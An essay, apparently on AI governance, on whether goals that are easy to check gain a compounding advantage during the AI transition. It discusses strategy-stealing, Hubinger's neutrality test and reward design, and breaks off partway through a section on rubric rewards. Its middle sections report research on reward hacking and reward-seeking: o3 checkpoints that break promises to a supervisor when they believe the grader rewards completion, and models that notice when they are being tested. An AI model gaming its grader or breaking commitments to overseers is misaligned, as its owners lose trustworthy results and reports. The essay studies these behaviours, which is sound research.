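# Whether the early advantage of easily specified goals fades or compounds during the AI transition

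## The question and the steps for answering it

Some goals are easier to give to an AI system than others, and people who write about the long-run effects of AI have worried for more than a decade that this could determine who owns what. If powerful AI works well for simple aims before it works well for complicated ones, people, companies or machines with simple aims will get a head start during the AI transition, the period in which AI takes over most economically and militarily important work. Even a few years of advantage in that period may matter a great deal. The head start might fade as methods improve, leave a lasting change in the distribution of wealth and power, or keep growing until those with simple goals hold most of both.

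Suppose two people with equal fortunes each hand their money to AI systems to pursue a goal. One wants to increase the balance of a particular fund. The other wants people to live well by their own standards. The first can check the balance every morning, and a developer can use it to compare two candidate systems thousands of times without asking anyone's opinion. The second has no comparable measure. Happiness surveys record only what people report, and no measurement she can take today will show whether people would want something different after thinking it over for ten years. She may get an AI that serves her badly, or she may restrict it and make most of the decisions herself, slowly.

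The first owner has an *easily specified goal*, meaning that people can check easily and reliably whether it has been achieved, so they can train or instruct an AI to pursue it. The second has *complex values*, which depend on many considerations, on context or on further reflection, and which no easy check captures. The *specification gap* is how much worse AI serves complex values than easily specified goals, at a given time and for a given effort. Either kind of goal can be good or bad. For example, a charity that counts vaccinated children has a goal that is fairly easy to specify, while a tyrant who wants posterity to revere him in a particular way has one that is hard to specify.

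### Specification, alignment and flexible influence

Specifying a system means deciding what it is for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this separately from checking that the finished system works as specified. The owner with the fund has little trouble with either task, but the other owner can't write her purpose down completely, so she also has no test for whether the system achieves it.

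Training comes between the two jobs, and it relies on scores. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that most of these scores are proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing unit tests for working code. AI systems learn to "reward hack", which means scoring well in ways nobody intended. This is less of a problem when the score closely matches the goal, but it can still happen. A system could tamper with the display that shows the fund's balance, for example, so "easily specified" is a matter of degree.

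Alignment is a wider problem than specification, because a perfectly worded purpose doesn't help if training produces a system that pursues something else. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, defined an AI as aligned, or more exactly "intent aligned", when it is trying to do what its user wants. The *alignment tax* is the extra resources or lost performance involved in making an AI serve the intended values. Both owners face this tax, and the specification gap is roughly the difference between the amounts they face. If AI were equally hard to align with any goal, the tax would be high but the gap would be zero.

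*Flexible influence* means resources and power whose final use the holder can decide later: money, land, computing hardware, political standing. It matters because the second owner may not need to explain "living well" to a machine yet. She might only need an AI that makes her richer and leaves her in control, and that instruction looks nearly as simple as "raise the balance of this fund". Much of the disagreement below is about whether it is that simple.

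### Where the worry comes from

An early statement of the question is *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, a blog post of 23 August 2014 (Christiano, 2014). Christiano predicted that with human-level AI, growth would accelerate, wages would fall very far, and human values would stop being the only goal-directed force shaping the future. The Centre for Effective Altruism's reprint misdates the post to 2013.

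The third prediction is the relevant one, and Christiano illustrates it with PepsiCo. It would be surprising if the company controlled 30% of the world's resources and spent them on a corporate mission that interests no human being. This doesn't happen today because PepsiCo consists of humans who are legally bound to act in the interest of other humans. Automation weakens this constraint, because a firm that manages itself can be useful to society while pursuing something nobody values for its own sake, such as its own profit. Close human supervision also becomes harder, and Christiano asks the reader to imagine 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers. Unsupervised systems would outnumber and outperform supervised ones, and he thought most people would not care enough about who holds the resources to do much about it.

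*Three impacts of machine intelligence* ends with the fear that our descendants might maximize uninteresting values that we gave them because they were "easily specified and instrumentally useful at the time". Being easy to specify gets a value into the machines, and being useful gets those machines resources. Profit meets both conditions, but the number of paperclips in a drawer is only easy to specify. Christiano described this part of the post as more speculative than the rest. He also thought coordination was more likely to prevent this impact than the others, since regulating it would sacrifice far less welfare than holding back growth or keeping humans in work.

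A few months earlier, Christiano (2014) had given a reason why an early advantage might matter so much. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, he wrote that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had only a small and unpredictable effect on today's world. He thought there was a good chance that AI would change this, and that the distribution shortly after human-level AI arrives could have very long-lasting consequences. Together, the two posts raise the worry that simple goals may do well early, and that early success may be what matters. Neither post explains why owners with other goals could not do the same things and keep up.

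### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the argument that humans can keep up with unaligned AI in gaining influence. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources end up going to things humans like. That follows if we accept the strategy-stealing assumption that any strategy the AI could use to gain long-run influence has a counterpart that a similarly sized group of humans could use to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one the opponent could have used.

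The argument behind it comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players picks an action and receives a nonnegative share of a total of 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if swapping the players only swaps their shares, so that a player's share does not depend on who the player is. Taylor proves that if a coalition in a symmetric unit-sum game has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* above 1, and knows the other side's policy, it can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

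The proof is short. For the case above, set *k* to 100.

1. Split the 99% into 99 groups, each as large as the 1%.
2. Let every group choose its actions by the same procedure as the 1%, independently of the others.
3. By symmetry all 100 groups now expect the same share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so the original 1% expects at most one hundredth.

The large coalition needs no more internal coordination than its small opponent has, because each group only has to coordinate within itself. However, the guarantee rises in steps as the coalition grows. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two thirds of the players cannot get more than half. Minorities get no guarantee. Taylor describes a game that splits the total among those who choose the most popular action. A majority can pick an action at random and have all its members play it, while everyone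 else can only guess which action it chose. The theorem is therefore reassuring for holders of complex values only while they are the large side.

Taylor raises the further difficulty that good moves in the real world depend on an agent's situation. An imitator therefore has to copy a method for turning one's own situation into a plan for gaining resources, and it isn't obvious how to infer that method from a rival's behaviour.

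For the two owners, though, the argument is weakest where it relies on symmetry. Both can take the same action, "Set a powerful AI to work on my goal", but the specification gap means that it works better for the owner whose goal is easier to specify. If each of the 99 groups gains influence only half as effectively as the 1%, and shares follow effectiveness, the 1% ends up with about 2%. A single round like that is bearable, but a separate and more important question is whether anything makes it repeat.

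Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default because it turns a vague concern into a list of specific ways the assumption could fail, and he adds that someone who found enough of them might eventually drop it. He finds it plausible because most ways of gathering resources look easy to copy. An aligned AI can do what an unaligned one does and put the money into a different account. Some strategies are harder to copy. For example, a parliament with obscure rules may allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values, and the disadvantaged side then has to be able to set up a different parliament.

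In the comments, Wei Dai doubts that "gain flexible influence for me" is as simple an instruction as it looks. Suppose a person is playing chess against a superhuman program and can see that the program is taking the better positions. The person can fix this only by handing every move to a program that plays directly to win, and then their own ideas about how to play no longer affect the game. Outside chess, the valuable positions include reputations, strategic locations and technologies with long lead times, and an owner may not recognize one as valuable until a rival has it. Christiano replies that an owner who expects her rivals' resources to prove more useful would want her AI to pursue the same ones, so an AI that serves her well would do so. This seems right, but it assumes that the AI serves her well in matters she can't check, which the specification gap puts in doubt.

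The forum's readers lean towards Dai. In a poll on the page, 23 of them estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median was 28%, and answers ranged from 5% to 75%. The group is small and self-selected, and the range is probably more informative than the median.

### Which failures favour simple goals

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them into groups in a comment, and one group covers cases where it is intrinsically easier to gain flexible influence for some goals than for others. Three of the eleven fall entirely within that group.

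The first concerns building AIs, and Christiano considers it the most important failure. He gives an extreme example. If smart AIs inevitably want to fill the universe with paperclips, then building a very smart AI is an excellent plan for someone who loves paperclips, and nobody else can copy it. Finnveden's version is milder and closer to the case of the two owners. It is easier to build AIs that pursue goals which are easy to check, so the owner with such a goal gets a better AI, even though neither owner has lost control of theirs.

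That milder version also answers a puzzle Rohin Shah raised in the same thread. Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep their 99%. He was less sure how the world would get there, since the scenarios he worries about are those where alignment fails, and in those he would expect unaligned AI to hold the majority. People with easily specified goals are a less contrived minority because they already exist and own things.

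The second is building institutions. If large groups of people work much better when they chase a measurable target, society may drift towards optimizing generalized versions of short-term metrics. The metrics would be generalized because a fixation on this quarter's figures tends to correct itself in the very long run. Christiano worries less about this than about AI because he thinks institutions are still weak compared with the humans in them. A company of 10,000 people may be smarter than any individual, but most of its influence passes to people through wages and dividends, which they use as they please. This is less reassuring in his own PepsiCo example, because a company without employees pays no wages.

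The third is coordination. Partners who want to increase the same number can write a contract, check what each of them contributes and split the proceeds. This is harder for partners who want people to flourish, because they have to agree on what flourishing is and may discover halfway through that they never agreed. Christiano expects groups with diverse preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, because otherwise there would be changes that everyone prefers. Dai answers that this amounts to saying coordination is easy, at least in the long run, and that it could well be hard.

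Finnveden partly covers some of the other failures. The shortest description of complex values may be "do what this person wants", which works only while that person is alive and of sound mind. An opponent can therefore threaten her life or persuade her to want something else. Neither attack works on a goal such as a fund balance, although machines have weak points of their own, such as the infrastructure they run on. Values that are easy to argue for also spread wherever humans still influence decisions, and a simple goal may have an advantage there too.

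The other items on the list favour different traits. Willingness to threaten extinction, recklessness and indifference to one's own survival can all win resources, but a ruthless actor may have them whether its goal is simple or complex. These traits matter for the future, but they can't be used to measure the advantage of having an easily specified goal.

Good technical solutions would not remove every boost to simple goals either, because people with complex values may not use a method that serves those values equally well. Christiano concedes in the comments that even once people understand alignment, some may hand their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". The resulting values then get what he calls "a natural boost".

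### Three outcomes, and two meanings of "transient"

We can give the two owners from earlier some invented growth rates. While the gap is open, the first owner's fortune grows by 20% a year and the second's by 15%. The *growth penalty* is the fraction by which the specification gap slows the growth of complex-value holders' resources, and here it is a quarter. After three years, the first owner holds about 53% of their joint wealth and the second 47%.

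Now suppose the gap closes, so that both fortunes grow by 20%. Equal growth doesn't change shares, so the split stays at 53 to 47 for as long as the rates stay equal. This is a *one-time advantage*, a lead that shifts resource shares once and then stops adding to the shift.

For the lead to vanish, the second owner would have to grow faster than the first for a while, perhaps because she can cheaply copy what he paid to develop, or a government would have to move money from him to her. The gap could also close before anyone has used it to gain significant resources.

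The lead can also become a *compounding advantage*, one that keeps increasing the holder's share over time. This can happen in two ways. The gap in growth rates may never close. If two equal fortunes grow at 20% and 15% a year, the first owner holds about 89% of the total after fifty years. Or the gap may close, but only after the larger fortune has begun to buy better AI, more hardware or friendlier laws, which increase it further.

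Someone who calls the early advantage of simple goals "transient" may mean that the difference in growth will disappear, or that the difference in holdings will. The first claim is much weaker, because it allows agents with simple goals to permanently own more than they would have otherwise, by any amount. Christiano and Dai discussed a similar case, in which some actors save more because they care more about the distant future. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics, and Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still lose us much of the universe's potential value. Both can be right, since Christiano was talking about growth and Dai about the amount already lost.

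When there are many actors on each side, it is convenient to state the result as *odds*, the resources of simple-goal actors divided by those of complex-value holders. A share of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To find out which of the three outcomes to expect, and at what odds, one has to:

1. Measure the specification gap as it stands now.
2. Estimate how fast it closes, through better alignment methods and through *diffusion*, the spread of methods and technology from leaders to followers.
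3. Turn the gap into a growth penalty and calculate what that does to the odds.
4. Test whether the lead would go on growing by itself after the gap had closed.
5. Date the point after which shares stop changing. That could be a *lock-in*, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, or the arrival of *defence-dominance*, a state of technology in which holding territory or resources is much cheaper than taking them.
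6. Weigh the possible responses, including postponing the choice of values, against the time that is left.

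## Measuring how much easier simple goals are to give to an AI

A goal can be simple because it takes few words to state or little work to check. The two often go together, as they do for the balance of a fund, but not always. "Find a diet that is good for most people" is a short instruction, but checking whether a proposed diet satisfies it would take years. "Build a website that does everything Instagram does" would need a very long specification, covering every button and error message, but anyone can open the finished site and quickly see whether it works. The diet and website examples come from AI researcher Jason Wei's July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.

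The length of a goal's description matters less than it used to. When programmers had to write goals in code, "help people live well" was useless as an instruction because it leaves almost everything out. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about how people live, so it can fill in much of what is missing. The difficulty now is that the trainer can't tell which of two candidate systems pursues the goal better.

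Current training therefore favours goals that are cheap to check, whatever their length. Wei's "verifier's law" puts this strongly: how easily we can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The reason lies in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A check that takes a second can drive a great many updates. One that takes ten years can't drive any that matter. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

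- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
- The check gives degrees of success, so a trainer can tell a slightly better solution from a slightly worse one.

The fund's balance scores well on most of these five properties, though less well than it seems. Over a month it depends largely on luck, so it is a noisy measure of how good the decisions behind it were. The goal of people living well by their own standards fails on the first property, because people disagree about what a good result would be, and it scores little better on the other four.

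Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of those benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also observes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If AI had improved just as fast at comforting the bereaved, the record of solved benchmarks might look much the same, since hardly anyone would have had a benchmark for it. I think the argument from how training works is better because it doesn't depend on which tests people chose to publish.

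How easy a goal is to check also depends partly on what people build. A competition problem becomes trivial to check once someone writes the answer key, and a program becomes easy to check once someone writes enough test cases. Rubrics and feedback from other AI systems can help in the same way with tasks whose right answers are less clear-cut.

### Hubinger's neutrality test

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2019 what it would mean for a method of building AI to be neutral between goals. If people with many different goals each receive an AI built by the same neutral method, the method shouldn't shift resources from some of them to others. His first formula is the standard deviation, across goals, of how much better each goal fares with the AI than it would if the AI did nothing. A result of zero means that every goal gains equally.

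The weak point is the units, because Hubinger has to assume that someone has already put different goals on a common scale. One goal may improve by a million dollars and another by a thousand years of healthy life. A commenter raised a related problem. A competent AI can make more paperclips, but no AI can make perpetual motion machines, so any set of goals that includes both will give a large standard deviation, even if the method favours nobody.

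Hubinger's 2020 version replaces the amount of improvement with a percentile. A training process is neutral if the standard deviation of opt_U(train(U)), taken over the goals U in a set Y, is small. The symbols have these meanings:

- *U* is a goal in the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible action a score.
- *Y* is the set of goals to compare. Hubinger's choice is the set of values people might actually want their AI systems to pursue.
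- train(*U*) is the model that comes out of the training process when someone puts in the goal *U*.
- opt_U is the model's optimization power for the goal *U*, in bits. To find it, rank all possible policies (rules for what to do in each situation) by how well they serve *U*. Then find the fraction *q* for which a random pick from the top *q* of the ranking does as well as the model. The optimization power is −log₂ *q*.

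With each extra bit, the model does as well as a random pick from a set half the size. Hubinger defines *q* as the smallest fraction whose random picks are at least as good as the model. That must be a slip, because smaller fractions always do at least as well, so the definition only works with the largest such fraction.

Suppose training for the fund balance produces a model as good as a random pick from the top 0.1% of policies, while training for people living well produces one only as good as a random pick from the top 10%. The fund model has −log₂ 0.001, or about 9.97 bits, and the other has −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. Their mean is 6.64 and each lies 3.32 away from it, so the standard deviation is 3.32 bits. The fund's owner has roughly the best of a thousand random policies, and the other owner has roughly the best of ten.

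Progress on complex goals narrows the gap only when it is faster than progress on simple ones. Suppose a better training method takes the fund model to the top 0.001% and the model with the complex goal to the top 0.1%. Both models have gained 6.64 bits, so the standard deviation is still 3.32, even though the complex goal is now served as well as the simple goal was before. If instead the model with the complex goal reaches the top 1% while the fund model stays where it was, the standard deviation falls by half, to 1.66.

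Percentiles make hard and easy goals comparable because they rank each policy against other policies on the same goal. Curing loneliness may be so hard that even the best 0.1% of policies achieve only a little. A model that achieves that little still scores 9.97 bits, the same as a model that makes a fortune in an easy market by being in the top 0.1% there. The score measures how much of what was achievable the training process found, which is what we want to know about the process. This works only if policies keep getting better all the way up the ranking. Hubinger notes that when large groups of policies do equally well on a goal, a model can look much more optimized than it is.

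The ranking also needs a rule for how much weight each policy gets. Hubinger suggests a universal prior, which gives more weight to policies with shorter descriptions. A policy that serves an intricate goal usually has to contain that goal, so it is long too and counts as rare. A model that serves every goal equally well would then score higher on the intricate ones. If one goal takes fifty more bits to write down than another, this effect alone could add roughly fifty bits to its score, far more than the difference of 6.64 in the toy case. Hubinger accepted a commenter's proposal to correct for the length of the goal. This correction largely removes the effect of length, so the test comes closer to measuring what we want it to.

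The standard deviation has two other drawbacks for our purpose. It doesn't show which goals training favours, so it would be just as large if training favoured complex ones. It also depends on the proportion of simple to complex goals. With 99 goals at the top 0.1% and one at the top 10%, it is only 0.66 bits, although the neglected goal still scores as low as before. The average score of the simple goals minus the average score of the complex ones would be more informative.

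Nobody can compute any of this for a real model, because the universal prior is uncomputable and we have no way to check how well people would live under each policy, which the ranking requires. The test is useful mainly as a definition. A rough substitute would be to rank an AI's work against that of people in the same occupation. If experts placed it in the top 1% of tax accountants but only in the top 40% of marriage counsellors, the difference would be a crude measure of the gap, though experts can also be wrong about what good counselling is.

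Hubinger cares about this property even when there is only one AI and one owner. His example is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who presumably wants the company to make money and also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. In the example, Pichai has an AI that tries to do whatever he asks but is much better at making money. He might give it more and more influence to make money without noticing that his other values are losing out. A commenter on the 2019 post asked why the owner couldn't tell such an AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it has worked out the rest. Perhaps Pichai could, if Google had no competitors. Hubinger worries that competition with companies using similar systems could effectively force him to let the AI go ahead.

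### The cost of aiming and the cost of the values

Even if every training process passed Hubinger's test, people with different values might still gain wealth at different rates. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two kinds of alignment tax. One is the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good values, which may be greater than for clicks because clicks are easier to measure. The other comes from the content of the values, because an agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal gives up whatever those methods would have earned, however well its AI understands the agent's values.

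He also distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children, the guard supplies the labour and the parent supplies the values. AI could likewise take over all the labour while human values still direct it, so human values need not be at a disadvantage just because human workers are. But some values do put their holders at a disadvantage. The holders may have to protect frail biological bodies, or use resources to ensure that their successors want the same things. They may also reject a winning strategy because it involves suffering, when a less reflective competitor would adopt it.

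Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. Both goals are easy to specify, but only the locust gets an advantage from what it wants.

Better methods of specifying goals can close only the first kind of gap. In the example of the two owners, one fortune grows at 20% a year and the other at 15%. If three of the five percentage points between them are due to the second owner's worse AI, and two are due to her refusal to invest in things that harm people, perfect specification would raise her growth rate to 18%. The other two points would remain until she changed her values or a law stopped everyone from making those investments.

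Hubinger's test leaves out the second kind because it ranks policies by how well they achieve the goal itself. An honest policy that earns less can still be in the top 0.1% for an owner who wants honesty. So a neutral training process doesn't guarantee that shares stay the same, although Hubinger introduced neutrality for that purpose.

The two taxes can look the same from outside. An owner who reviews every decision her AI makes may be slow because she can't tell whether the AI has understood her, or because she thinks people should make such decisions themselves. One way to tell is to ask whether she would keep reviewing if she trusted the AI completely. If she would stop, the delay is due to the specification gap.

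### What the scores say

AI has made very large gains on tasks with checkable answers. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem no AI had solved.

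For goals that are harder to specify, OpenAI scored its own models on a set of "beneficial traits" and found substantial improvements across them from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. The company presents the traits as a starting point for research, not as an answer to which values AI should have. The result counts against the idea that models improve only at tasks with known correct answers. It doesn't show whether the gap narrowed, because a trait score and a share of problems solved have no common unit. Both goals might have gained equally, as in the toy case where the standard deviation stayed at 3.32. I put little weight on any claim about the size of the gap that rests on two such series.

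### Following the grader

A more direct approach is to put the checkable goal and the intended goal in conflict inside one model and see which it follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this with unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one long RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The paper defines "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader's preferences.

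Ordinary testing can't detect this, because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers when the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two. The documents had to describe the leadership's wishes as well as the grader, because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and follow it to serve them.

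Both copies then faced a coding job that they needed a certain file-editing tool to finish, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. In a late version of the model, the copy whose grader supposedly rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy whose grader supposedly rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. In an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Changing the grader's supposed preference from honesty to completion thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training.

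The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. It usually broke the promise, and became honest mainly when it had learned that honesty would score well. The early model broke fewer promises with either set of documents than with none. The researchers suspect this is because all the documents discuss honesty a lot.

The researchers also ran the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested every pair of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. During training, the models sided increasingly with the grader in every pair that included it. Results for the pairs without the grader changed little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four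 main tests. It was smaller on the other two, where the evidence was mixed, and the researchers do not know why.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to each please a known authority, then tested whether the experiment could identify that authority. It could for all but the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this to the model having learned its role only weakly, which is plausible, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method detects loyalty to users.

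A model that follows its grader serves a goal only as well as the grader measures it. The owner of the fund loses little, because a grader can check the balance. For the owner who wants people to live well, the grader will be some rubric or rating, and her AI will pursue a good score on it. Still, the models tested were intermediate versions without safety training, and the figures for promises don't describe any product.

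The effect also doesn't seem to follow automatically from this kind of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL on verifiable tasks, and did not find it. This was a project for a training course and covered one model, so I wouldn't treat it as a refutation. But it suggests that something about the o3 run matters besides its use of checkable rewards.

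*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes RL with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that links the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is correlated with reproductive success. With reward in place of reproductive success, the formula closely matched the results of a constructed test. Traits that were positively correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated traits declined. A trait that never appeared in the model's behaviour could not change at all. This means that training strengthens a value no grader measures if the value tends to accompany high scores, erodes it if it tends to accompany low ones, and otherwise leaves its average level about the same.

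Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to measure the training pressures that make traits more common. Most arguments about why traits spread have so far been qualitative, and measurements would give researchers a shared way to test them.

One such argument is about the variety of training tasks, which might be what set the o3 run apart. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If training is split evenly among a hundred kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one of them is reinforced in a hundredth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of it. In the toy model, enough variety lets reasoning about reward dominate by the end, even if it is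 very rare at the start. A commenter on *Physics of RL* added that what the model learns in one environment has to carry over to the others. If it doesn't, the general strategy has no special advantage.

An obvious way to narrow the gap is to add many softer tasks to training, each with its own grader. If the hypothesis is right, this would also strengthen the AI's tendency to work out what graders reward, so the quality of those graders would matter even more.

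### Solving and understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians are already arguing about a gap of this kind in their own field. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argue that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it.

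Proving a hard theorem used to be a good proxy for understanding, because whoever proved it had generally understood something new and could explain it to others. Proofs are also close to ideal for training AI, since a proof checker can confirm them quickly and mathematicians agree on what counts as correct. There is no such check for understanding. Once AI could produce a proof without any person following it, a proof was no longer good evidence that someone had understood something new. As a result, prizes and jobs that go to whoever proves the theorem began to reward something slightly different from before.

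STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to bring the harder goal back. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

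The video is meant to check understanding, and reviewing it takes more time than checking a proof. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. At twenty minutes per video, reviewing them all would take 555 hours. The video is still a proxy, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for but would take reviewers even more time.

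AI has not necessarily reduced understanding. A mathematician can ask a model to explain a proof, and may learn more than they would alone. The dispute is good evidence that AI serves one goal much better than the other, or at least that we can only measure how well it serves one of them. Which of these is true matters a lot, but is hard to tell from outside.

### Errors that distort the measurement

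The most common error in measuring the specification gap is probably ignoring unequal effort. The gap compares goals at the same level of effort, but AI companies train their models extensively on coding and give few goals like the second owner's comparable attention. If a model is excellent at programming and mediocre at advising a family, some of the difference would disappear if companies spent as much on training it to give advice. It is unclear how much. Companies focus on coding partly because each dollar buys more improvement there, since code is easy to check.

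Two estimates are therefore useful. The gap at equal effort shows what methods could achieve if people cared enough to make that effort. The gap at actual effort is larger, and it determines the growth penalty because owners have to use the AI systems that exist.

The gap can also mislead when a test is near its ceiling. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is 97.6%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. If that score rose to 99% over the next year while some measure of good advice rose from 60% to 80%, the gap in percentage points would shrink by about half, even if mathematical ability had grown faster than ever on problems outside the benchmark. Tracking the gap over time therefore requires continually replacing easy tests with harder ones.

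I think the most serious error is to measure the complex goal with a simple check. If we score the AI's advice with a rubric, we measure how well the AI satisfies the rubric, which is itself an easily specified goal. As the AI gets better at satisfying graders, the gap between simple and complex goals will seem to shrink.

Models can also recognize when they are being tested, and OpenAI notes that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues found a model that sided with users over the grader because it had concluded that graders would reward this. Errors of this kind make the gap look smaller than it is, while unequal effort makes it look larger than it would be at equal effort, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

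The alternative is to pay for slow checks on a small sample, for example by asking people a year later whether they are glad they took an AI's advice. The results would be more convincing than rubric scores, but the model would probably be out of date by the time they came in.

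## Estimating how fast the gap closes

A wide gap that lasts two years may do less harm than a narrow one that lasts fifty, so we also need to estimate how quickly the gap closes. One reason to expect it to close soon is that language models already contain a lot of information about what people value.

### Pointing at values instead of writing them out

For a long time the main reason to expect a lasting gap was the complexity-of-value thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. It holds that human values have no short description, because people care about many separate things and no simple principle generates the list. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a machine that makes a specified event happen without regard to anything else. A man whose mother is in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes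 and throws her dead body far away. He could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, and every further condition leaves other ways for the wish to go wrong. *Value is Fragile* (2009) adds that omitting a single value could ruin the result. A powerful AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might spend the rest of time repeating one excellent experience.

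In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 could tell that the man wants his mother alive and unhurt, and could judge most everyday outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. It had learned human values from text, so a developer could refer to them in a few words, much as a patient can ask for "whatever a good doctor would do" without knowing any medicine. Even if human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, the developer no longer has to spell them out.

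Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it pursue them. Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* had made the same distinction. Barnett, however, was arguing that developers now had a function that scores outcomes roughly as a person would, not that understanding was enough. Training requires such scores, and he thought many people had expected the function to be very hard to build.

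How fast the specification gap closes depends a lot on whether a model's scores stay accurate when a capable system searches for high-scoring outcomes. GPT-4 may grade a hundred ordinary plans sensibly. But if a system generates a billion plans and submits the one with the highest grade, that plan may be excellent, or it may be the one that GPT-4 misjudges most. A model's knowledge of human values closes the gap only as far as developers can turn it into a reliable reward.

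### Replacing the cheap check

One way to do this is to write down principles and let an AI apply them. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where the "constitution" was a short list of principles about harmful answers. Training went as follows:

1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful reply.
2. It criticizes its own answer in the light of a principle from the list, then rewrites the answer.
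3. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The improved model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge chooses the one that fits a principle better.
5. A further model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

People wrote the principles but did not label individual answers as harmful or harmless. Using AI feedback instead makes checking quick and inexpensive, but it doesn't guarantee that the grades reflect the quality of the answers. The principles also leave much to the judge's interpretation, because "choose the less harmful answer" is hardly more precise than "help people live well". Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is far longer and mostly explains its reasons, in the hope that the model can handle cases no rule covers.

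Rubrics give the judge more guidance. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a good reference answer as a guide. In one version of the method, essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. The reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight. Suppose a medical question has two essential criteria, one important one and one mistake to avoid, for a total of 3.6. An answer that misses only the important criterion gets 2.9/3.6, or about 0.81. In another version, which worked better overall, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

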